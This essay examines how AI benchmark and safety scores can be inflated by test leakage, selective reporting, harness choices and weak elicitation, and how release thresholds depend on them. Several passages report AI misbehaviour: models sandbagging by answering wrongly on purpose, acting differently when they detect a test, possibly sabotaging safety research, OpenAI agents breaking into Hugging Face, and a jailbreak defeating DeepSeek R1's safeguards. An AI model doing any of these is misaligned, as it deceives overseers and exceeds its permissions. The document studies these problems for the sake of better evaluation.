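| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The two smallest losses overstate memorisation, because about a third of each comes from WinoGrande. That test uses pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model given one sentence can produce the other without having memorised it.

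The adjusted average is a lower bound because it assumes that a model would fail every question it can recite. ERNIE's score on GSM8K drops from 91.2% to 17.2%, but a model can memorise a problem and also be able to solve it. The paper's figures make it possible to work out how ERNIE did on the questions it did not reproduce:

| Benchmark | All questions | Leaked questions marked wrong | Only questions ERNIE did not reproduce | Best of the other three models, all questions |
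|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97.3% | 95.8% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86.5% | 85.3% |
| GPQA | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50.2% | 50.9% |

If the leaked questions were as hard as the rest, score inflation was about 9 points on GPQA, 5 on GSM8K and 1 on OpenBookQA. These amounts are far smaller than those the full adjustment removes, but the inflation on GPQA is enough to eliminate ERNIE's lead.

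Leaks that the researchers missed could make the true inflation larger. On HumanEval+, which uses the same problems as HumanEval with more thorough tests, MiMo reproduced 72% of the problem descriptions. Only 8% of the problems counted as leaked, because the answer also had to match the reference solution word for word. The adjusted score is a lower bound on ability only if the check found every leak, since a model that had memorised many questions without reciting them could have less ability than even that score suggests.

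### Hidden rules and altered tasks

The same researchers looked for leaks in finished AI agents, using Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work on a computer's command line. Some of its tasks have grading rules that the instructions don't mention. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such a rule while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for the earlier Kimi K3. A more capable model might be better at guessing sensible rules, but guessing doesn't easily explain a result from the study the researchers were repeating. Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) had edited a task to contradict its hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 kept following the old one.

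A check on altered tasks gave less certain results. DeepSWE is a set of 113 programming tasks that, according to Epoch AI, its makers wrote from scratch to limit contamination. For a second benchmark, MaxxBench, Lo and Lo (2026) changed the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks and updated the tests to match. The *Benchleaking* researchers ran two agents on both versions:

| Share of tasks solved | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
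|---|---|---|
| Original version | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Altered version | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop, in points | 13.3 | 15.8 |

They interpret the drops as a sign that leading models may overfit to particular benchmarks. But the altered tasks may be harder, in which case even an agent that had never trained on anything like DeepSWE would do worse on them. Models from two developers showed similar drops, which fits both explanations equally well. Someone could test which is right by giving both versions of the tasks to human programmers, or to a model that finished training before DeepSWE came out.

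Some changes were very small, such as requiring lowercase filenames. An agent that fails because of such a change has a real weakness, since its users will also have unusual requirements. But the failure doesn't prove that the agent was trained on the benchmark, because poor attention to instructions could also cause it.

A harder test can easily look like evidence of overfitting, as happened with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on them, but the ranking of the models barely changed, and each point gained on the old test generally came with a gain of more than a point on the new one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) then found, in *Identifying Statistical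 Bias in Dataset Replication*, that the method of selecting the new photographs had made them harder to classify. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. The progress made over years of competition on this public test was therefore mostly real.

Hugh Zhang and colleagues also tested models on a fresh version of GSM8K, with about 1,200 new problems matched to the originals in difficulty (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but many of the leading ones did about as well as before, which suggests the new problems weren't much harder. Models that were better at reproducing GSM8K questions also tended to have larger drops, as would be expected if their training data were contaminated.

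### Benchmarks that developers report and those they ignore

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues found no clear sign that developers inflate the scores they report. They compared nine benchmarks on which leading developers had reported scores with ten on which those developers had not. They used only benchmarks created since 2024 so that the two groups would be similarly difficult.

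Estimated ability was only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks than on the others. The leading models gained 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals two or three months of progress. When the benchmarks were divided at random, the gap was at least that large about 22% of the time on average. Such a small gap is evidence against the view that most recent progress is score inflation.

The result is weaker evidence that developers don't inflate scores at all. If the gaps from random divisions follow a bell curve, the real gap would need to be about twice as large to be statistically significant. Ho and colleagues also avoided models that developers had heavily tuned for a single benchmark, which is sensible when estimating general progress but leaves out the most likely cases of inflation. An average over many developers can also hide a serious problem with one of them, as ERNIE's results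 show. A gain of 0.12 units is more than half the distance between the first and tenth models, so a developer that gained that much while its rivals gained nothing could climb several places.

Zhu's results also suggest that score inflation on individual benchmarks is limited. In July 2026, Zhu collected scores on twelve benchmarks for 96 versions of leading models, counting different reasoning settings of one model separately. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and a single factor accounted for about three-quarters of the variation they shared. If developers had inflated scores by very different amounts on different benchmarks, the scores would probably have been less correlated. But a developer that prepares for all twelve benchmarks can raise its scores on them together, so a high correlation doesn't rule out inflation across all twelve.

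### Publishing the best result

A developer can also move up a leaderboard by choosing which result to publish. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that a few large developers could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Gordienko and colleagues cite the paper as a detailed account of systematic gaming.

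As in the earlier example of ten versions, the best rating would be too high even if all 27 were equally good. To show the effect of chance, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. The copies' ratings differed by 17 points, with four other models ranked between them. But real versions also differ in quality, so choosing the best of 27 can produce a better model as well as a score raised by chance. The site's operators replied that any developer could submit more versions and that doing so was not unfair to the others.

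The published score also needs to come from the model people can use. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high Arena rating for an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. TechCrunch reported that when the Arena tested the standard version, it ranked below several models that were months old.

The software around a model can make an even larger difference. ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on the adapted set-up and 62.7% on the standard one, so the newer model gained 7.6 points on the standard set-up and had almost no room to improve on the adapted one. The standard set-up is better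 for comparing models from different developers.

### One success or reliable success

Most leaderboards count how often a model is right on a single try. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces a benchmark that also checks whether a model answers the same question, and slight variations of it, correctly every time. Its 544 questions are easy for people. One asks for the colours of certain letters in a photograph of a neon sign.

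*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, the average for those five was 86%. A model with a 97% chance of success on each try would answer the same question correctly five times in a row 86% of the time if its errors were independent. If it always failed the same 3% of questions, it would still score 97%. The lower result therefore suggests that many errors occur on some tries but not others, which a single try can't show.

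All five models would qualify for a prize that required 95% on a single try, but perhaps none is reliable enough for work where any error would be serious. Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text.

The researchers built the benchmark from questions that some model had already got wrong, so its questions are not a fair sample of everyday ones. A model that failed a question by bad luck will often pass it next time, so later scores can rise a little without any gain in ability. Google is asking the public for more questions that current models fail, which will keep the test difficult but add to this problem.

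### How many tests a developer would have to rig

Many leaderboards combine several tests into one ranking. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many of those tests a developer would have to train on to take first place. They assumed that a model would get a perfect score on every test it trained on and that its other scores would stay the same.

Suppose a leaderboard averages ten tests. A model averaging 70 would need to gain more than 80 points in total to overtake one averaging 78. If its two lowest scores were 50 and 55, perfect scores on those two tests alone would put it ahead by adding 95 points.

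Other ranking rules make it harder to come first by training on the tests. A model's win rate on a test is the share of models it equals or beats, so a huge gain counts only for the rivals the model overtakes. Under pairwise majority, the winner must equal or beat each rival on at least half of the tests. The table shows how many tests the typical model would need to train on to come first on two real leaderboards.

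| Ranking rule | MMLU, 57 subjects and 22 models | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks and 4,507 models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Average win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Models already near the top need to train on fewer subjects to reach first place. When models are ranked by average score, 14% of those on the MMLU leaderboard could come first by training on five subjects or fewer.

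Finding the smallest set of tests to train on can be extremely hard in theory when the leaderboard uses win rates. But Gordienko and colleagues found the exact set for both leaderboards with standard software, so this difficulty gives little protection. Their assumptions favour the cheating developer in one respect, since even ERNIE scored only 91% on GSM8K after memorising most of it. However, training on some tests could raise scores on related ones, so a developer might need to train on fewer than the table shows.

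When a leaderboard ranks models by win rate, adding a new model can change the order of two models already on it, even if neither has changed. Partly for that reason, HELM, which had used win rates, chose average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025. Gordienko and colleagues calculated that average scores are easier to rig than win rates.

The scoring rule can change a leaderboard's ranking even when nobody games the tests. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, compared two leaderboards for agents that make software run faster. Eight agents appeared on both, and the leaderboards ranked 9 of the 28 pairs in opposite orders. On one leaderboard, an agent's ten worst tasks out of 498 carried 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in its score. When Chen and colleagues limited the penalty for very poor results, six of the eight agents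 changed places. A developer that knew the original rule could gain more by fixing a few of the worst results than by improving on hundreds of ordinary tasks.

### The Netflix Prize

A prize can avoid some of these problems by stating one measure in advance and keeping the deciding test secret. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million to the first team that could predict its customers' film ratings at least 10% more accurately than its own system. Netflix measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, which is roughly the size, in stars, of a typical mistake. Its system's error was 0.9525, so the threshold was 0.8572.

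Netflix gave teams about 100 million past ratings and asked them to predict 2.8 million hidden ones. It scored predictions for half of the hidden ratings on a public leaderboard and used the other half to choose the winner. Teams couldn't tell which half a rating belonged to, so they couldn't tune their predictions to the public half alone.

The winning team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, combined hundreds of prediction models. In 2009, after almost three years of competition, it reached an improvement of 10.09% on the public half and 10.06% on the secret half, so nearly all of the gain carried over to ratings that no team had been able to tune for. Another team matched the winner's final result but submitted it 20 minutes later and won nothing.

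Netflix never used the complete winning system. Amatriain and Basilico (2012), who worked there, explained in *Netflix Recommendations: Beyond the 5 stars* that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. By then the company had also moved into streaming, where it could learn from what people watched as well as how they rated films.

Netflix did use two methods from the entry that won a smaller $50,000 progress prize in 2007. One was matrix factorisation, which describes each customer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the lists match. The other was a type of neural network. Together they reduced the error to about 0.88, an improvement of roughly 7.6%. This was most, but not all, of the improvement required for the million-dollar prize, and the methods were simple enough to run.

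Matrix factorisation became a standard method for recommendation systems, partly because teams published their work during the contest. It might have spread anyway, since researchers already knew the basic idea. Blending many models also became common in later prediction contests. In those contests, as in this one, small gains could decide the winner and nobody had to maintain the resulting system.

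The Netflix threshold did not measure the risk to customers' privacy. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed they could identify some customers in the supposedly anonymous data by comparing their ratings with public film reviews. Netflix cancelled a planned second contest in 2010 after a lawsuit and questions from regulators about privacy.

### The ARC Prize

The ARC Prize also offered an award for reaching a threshold score, which went unclaimed for years while smaller prizes rewarded partial progress. In 2024 it offered $600,000 for a score of 85% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, and the best eligible entry scored 53.5%. The contest moved to the harder ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, and four teams passed 85% in 2026.

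Winners must publish their methods, which has helped later entrants. Several of the best teams in 2024 used test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on each new puzzle's solved examples before it answers. The NVIDIA team that won in 2025 built on one of those systems and added its own artificial puzzles. These methods seem to have spread mainly from one year's entries to the next, and there is little evidence that companies use the winning programs for practical work. It is too early to say what will become of the 2026 winners' programs.

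The contest limits how much computing an entry can use. Without a limit, a developer could raise its score by paying for far more attempts on each puzzle. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model was tested on a set of original ARC puzzles that the foundation kept off the web. It scored 75.7% within the foundation's $10,000 limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. Only the second run would have passed a threshold of 85%, although the model had the same training in both. o3 was not a contest entry, so it could not win the prize.

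Results on ARC-AGI-2 from late 2025 show a similar trade-off between score and cost:

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA team, contest winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Poetiq's solver, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 |

The contest's secret puzzles differed from those used to test the other two systems, so the scores are not exactly comparable. Even so, the most accurate system cost 150 times as much per puzzle as the contest winner. A cost limit makes entrants look for more efficient methods, whereas without a limit, the reward for reaching a threshold can go to whoever spends the most.

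Keeping the puzzles secret also restricts which AI systems can enter. Contest programs run without internet access, so they can't send puzzles to a commercial model running on its developer's computers. This excludes the strongest models unless their developers hand over copies. A prize can therefore go unclaimed even if an existing AI system could pass the threshold.

Outsiders can use a secret test as an audit only if its results are published. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, has 2,500 public questions and a private set for detecting overfitting. Scale AI, which runs the benchmark's leaderboard with the Center for AI Safety, said on the leaderboard page that it was not reporting scores on the private set. Readers of that page therefore could not tell whether a model's score on the public questions held up on the private ones.

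## AI release rules that depend on a safety score

A score can also determine whether a developer may release an AI model. Some rules allow release if the model scores high enough on a test of safe behaviour. Others use a test for a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and place extra duties on the developer if the score is too high.

A developer benefits from a score that overstates a model's safety when the model must behave safely to pass, and from a score that understates its abilities when a dangerous ability brings extra duties. An easy way to get a low ability score is to test the model in ways that don't bring out its full ability. Suppose duties begin at 50% on a test of hacking skill, and a model scores 40% when it answers directly but 60% with software tools and several attempts. A developer that tests only direct answers avoids the duties, even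 though the model is just as dangerous. GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a change of harness, which suggests that such gaps can be large.

Outsiders also have to check the two scores differently. They audit a score for safe behaviour by looking for requests that the model handles badly, and a score for a dangerous ability by trying harder to get the model to show it. One clear success can show that the model has the ability, but many failures may only mean that the testers used the wrong method.

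### China's pass marks

China has an unusually numerical rule for safe behaviour. Its national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. It grew out of a technical document from the committee that manages such standards, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The standard covers AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and supports their registration with the authorities. These are its main tests of what a model produces:

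| Test | Size of question bank | Questions drawn | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of 31 listed risks | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% of answers |
| Model refuses what it should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Model answers what it should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 31 risks include inciting the overthrow of the socialist system, discrimination, disclosure of trade secrets and grossly inaccurate medical information. The score therefore measures something different from what many Western researchers call safety.

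A model that refused every question would pass one of the two refusal tests and fail the other, so a developer can't meet both pass marks just by making the model more cautious.

The 90% pass mark applies to the average across all the risks, so safe answers on some risks can make up for unsafe answers on others. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 questions concern the promotion of terrorism, the minimum for that risk. A model that answered all 50 unsafely would lose only 2.5 points. If its other answers were safe, it could fail completely on four risks of that size and still pass with exactly 90%. The refusal test is stricter. With 20 of 500 questions on each risk, a model could wrongly answer every question about one risk and pass with 96%, but if it did so for two risks, it would fail with 92%.

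The standard also suggests that providers build a bank of questions that draw unsafe answers from their model, use the bank to improve the model, and then test it again. This may improve safety, since a model trained to decline one dangerous request may decline others. But the provisions on training and question banks don't require the training questions to differ from those in the assessment, so a model could pass by learning the test questions.

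Providers must update the assessment questions at least once a month, which makes memorisation less useful. However, new questions on the same topics would not reveal a risk that the question bank never covered. Providers, regulators and outside evaluators may all use the method, so a provider may assess itself with questions it wrote. The organisations that drafted the standard included Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek.

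*Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, a report by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (2025), tested models with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The evaluation was not a test of regulatory compliance.

The American testers ran downloaded copies of the model before the national standard took effect, without any filters DeepSeek might add to its own service. A model can also refuse direct requests and still comply with a jailbreak. The result shows that safeguards in a widely used Chinese model were easy to get around, but it doesn't show whether an approved service would fail China's test. It also doesn't compare models from before and after the pass marks applied, so it can't show whether the pass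 marks made models safer.

### Extra duties for dangerous abilities

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that adds duties when a model reaches a dangerous ability.

| Framework | Level | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems, one for automated research | Planned protections for each threshold, such as stronger security and monitoring |
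| OpenAI | High | No release until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk |
| OpenAI | Critical | Safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Tracked Capability Level | Assessment and protections in proportion to a significant risk |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Critical Capability Level | The strictest oversight and protections |

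The developers describe most of these levels in words rather than numbers. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The few numbers mostly concern AI research. Anthropic's threshold for automated research applies if AI doubles the rate of progress, or if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes a similar number in its Critical level for self-improvement, which applies if a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

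The companies mostly test their own models and decide what the results mean. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies with such policies. Eight of the policies set conditions for halting development plans, and seven covered elicitation.

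Anthropic used to fix more of its rules in advance. In its first policy, in 2023, it promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In October 2024 it stopped naming the deciding tests beforehand, because its best tests kept changing and a fixed test might miss new risks or trigger protections too early. It also dropped a rule to use 1% of computing power for elicitation. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. It says it can't promise to follow those recommendations alone, because less careful developers could then set the pace of development.

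Without a fixed test, a developer has less to gain from gaming any particular test, but more freedom to decide that a model falls below the threshold.

Requiring evidence that an ability is absent can reduce the reward for weak elicitation. A poor test helps the developer if duties begin only once a test demonstrates the ability. If the duties apply unless the developer can rule the ability out, a poor test should leave the question open, so the duties remain. Anthropic adopted such a rule in October 2024, requiring a positive case that a model was well short of a threshold. Its current policy no longer includes that rule, and the threshold for automated research now counts as met if Anthropic determines that it has been. Google could not rule out several thresholds for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Gemini 4 Argon*. Mowshowitz also complained that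 many of the scores in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) were impossible to interpret.

OpenAI went further in December 2025, when it said it would plan as though its new models could reach the High level in cybersecurity (Coulton, 2025). A developer that plans this way gains nothing from a low score, because it already assumes the model has met the threshold.

The Tracked Capability Levels in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* may also give a developer less reason to keep a score just below a threshold. They start some duties before a model reaches a critical level, so the duties increase in two smaller steps instead of one large one.

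OpenAI did change its behaviour when a model came close to a threshold. It paused work on a model called Astra on 7 August 2026 after internal tests suggested the model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the month before, so the company had a strong reason to be careful even without a threshold. By then it was also rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A company that writes its own threshold can move it when a model gets close, whether or not the change is justified.

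### Has progress doubled?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, shows how hard even a simple number can be to apply. The company defines doubling as two years of normal progress in one year. If models normally become 9 times better in a year, measured by the computing power needed for the same gain, doubling means they become 81 times better (9 × 9). The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has sustained without that help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the change, and progress must seem likely to speed up further.

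Anthropic revised this threshold on 8 July 2026. Under the new wording, a steady or slowing pace of progress doesn't meet it, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of a process in which AI improvements lead to further improvements, and it acknowledges that this has been hard to define.

Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 in its August risk report. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR, which had access to the unredacted version, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR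 and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking it had not.

METR also estimated the pace from benchmark scores and found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The threshold of 2 is inside that range, so the data can't show whether Anthropic had reached it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had reached it. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

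On 10 November, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen in current models. Zinner points out that benchmark trends show faster research only after it has happened, so waiting for them could make a safety decision too late. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecasts, because the company has kept some of them confidential.

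Anthropic declared that it had crossed a threshold when it could have argued that the evidence was unclear, which a simple theory of incentives would not predict. One explanation is that it was about to sell shares to the public, so hiding an important fact risked legal trouble, and investors may welcome faster progress. Anthropic had also chosen the duties itself. They include stronger security, records of all critical development work and outside review of some risk reports, but no automatic pause. A developer might be less forthcoming if crossing a threshold stopped it from releasing a profitable model.

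If Anthropic's models had become better only at benchmarks, their inflated scores would make progress seem faster than it was, and the company would cross the threshold too early.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A model can also reach a safety score without any work on safety, because it is more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the scores of many language models on ordinary benchmarks into a single measure of general ability, then compared it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. The correlation was about 0.8 for both a test of moral judgement and a test of common misconceptions. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous. General ability was much less correlated with some other measures, including a test of bias.

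At a correlation of 0.8, differences in general ability account for about 64% of the variation in safety scores. Some of this reflects a real benefit to users; for example, a model that knows more makes fewer false statements. But a developer that had only built a more capable model could present the gain as progress on safety, which is the practice the paper's title refers to.

The correlation also makes it hard to judge whether a release rule works. Suppose each new generation of models gains 6 points on a safety test just by understanding the questions better. If the first generation scored 80, the second would score 86 and the third 92. If a government introduced a pass mark of 90 after the first generation, the third would pass, and the rule would seem to have worked even if nobody had responded to it. To isolate the rule's effect, researchers would need to compare models of similar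 general ability.

The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since changed how they train for safety, so the correlations may have changed. Scores on tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests could also fall as ability rises, if more capable models were better at following harmful instructions.

### A large fall in covert actions

Training aimed directly at safe behaviour can greatly change a score. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, tried to stop two OpenAI models from taking covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting important information. For example, a model might find a note saying that a high score would count against it, then give wrong answers on purpose. A release rule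 with a threshold for dangerous abilities might encourage this behaviour.

The researchers trained the models to consider a short set of rules against deception before acting. They then ran 26 kinds of test that differed from the training tasks:

| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

Memorised answers can't explain such a fall, because the tests were new to the models. But the researchers couldn't attribute all of it to a change in the models' dispositions. After training, the models mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be taking a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning, and rarer when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore apply only when a model thinks someone is testing it, and the experiment doesn't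 show how much.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) explain in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes any safety score weaker evidence of what they will do in real use.

### Outside evaluators

Developers have begun to let outsiders check their safety claims. What these outsiders can learn depends on their access, and the public sees only the findings they are allowed to publish.

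Souly and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether four models, including a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research. They found no sabotage, but warned that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it would not be caught. They could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

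METR worked with Anthropic under two arrangements in 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked or cut the review, but it made no cuts and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had much wider access, including staff interviews and scores for unreleased models. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check but said the details could help other developers go faster.

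Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced a separate arrangement in which six METR staff work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow cuts.

METR's reviews gave the public a more accurate picture. Without them, readers of Anthropic's August report would have known only that the acceleration was below a factor of 2, not that it might be as high as 1.97. But METR assessed the pace and risks of development at particular dates and did not test whether outside review makes models safer. Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR published its findings, but Anthropic had already warned that this might be imminent, so the timing doesn't show that METR changed the company's mind.

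### Safety cases and unannounced tests

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on safety cases. A safety case can cover security, monitoring and past incidents as well as test scores, so raising one score should not be enough to win approval. It also gives a reviewer specific claims to challenge. Its weakness is that the developer usually writes it and chooses the evidence.

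OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says the company is still working toward full safety cases. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by its staff, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that such requirements slow the company's releases and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. A delay gives staff time to find and fix problems, but OpenAI doesn't report how many dangerous faults the reviews found or whether the released models caused less harm.

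Unannounced tests with private questions, run on the version that customers use, would make it harder for a developer to train on the questions or to submit a specially tuned model, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena. But an evaluator without enough time, computing power and access could still fail to bring out the model's full ability.

The best evidence for independent checks comes from other fields. In New York, the excess of exam marks just above the pass mark disappeared once schools stopped marking their own pupils' papers. That reform removed one kind of manipulation, but AI developers could use others. None of the AI evaluations described here compares the safety of similar models with and without unannounced tests.

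METR's reviews and the companies' own accounts also don't compare the safety of models before and after a release threshold took effect while allowing for changes in general ability. OpenAI's recent reforms would be especially hard to judge this way, because after the Hugging Face break-in it added monitoring, cut frontier training off from the live internet and introduced safety cases within a few months. If its next models cause fewer incidents, any of those changes could be the reason.
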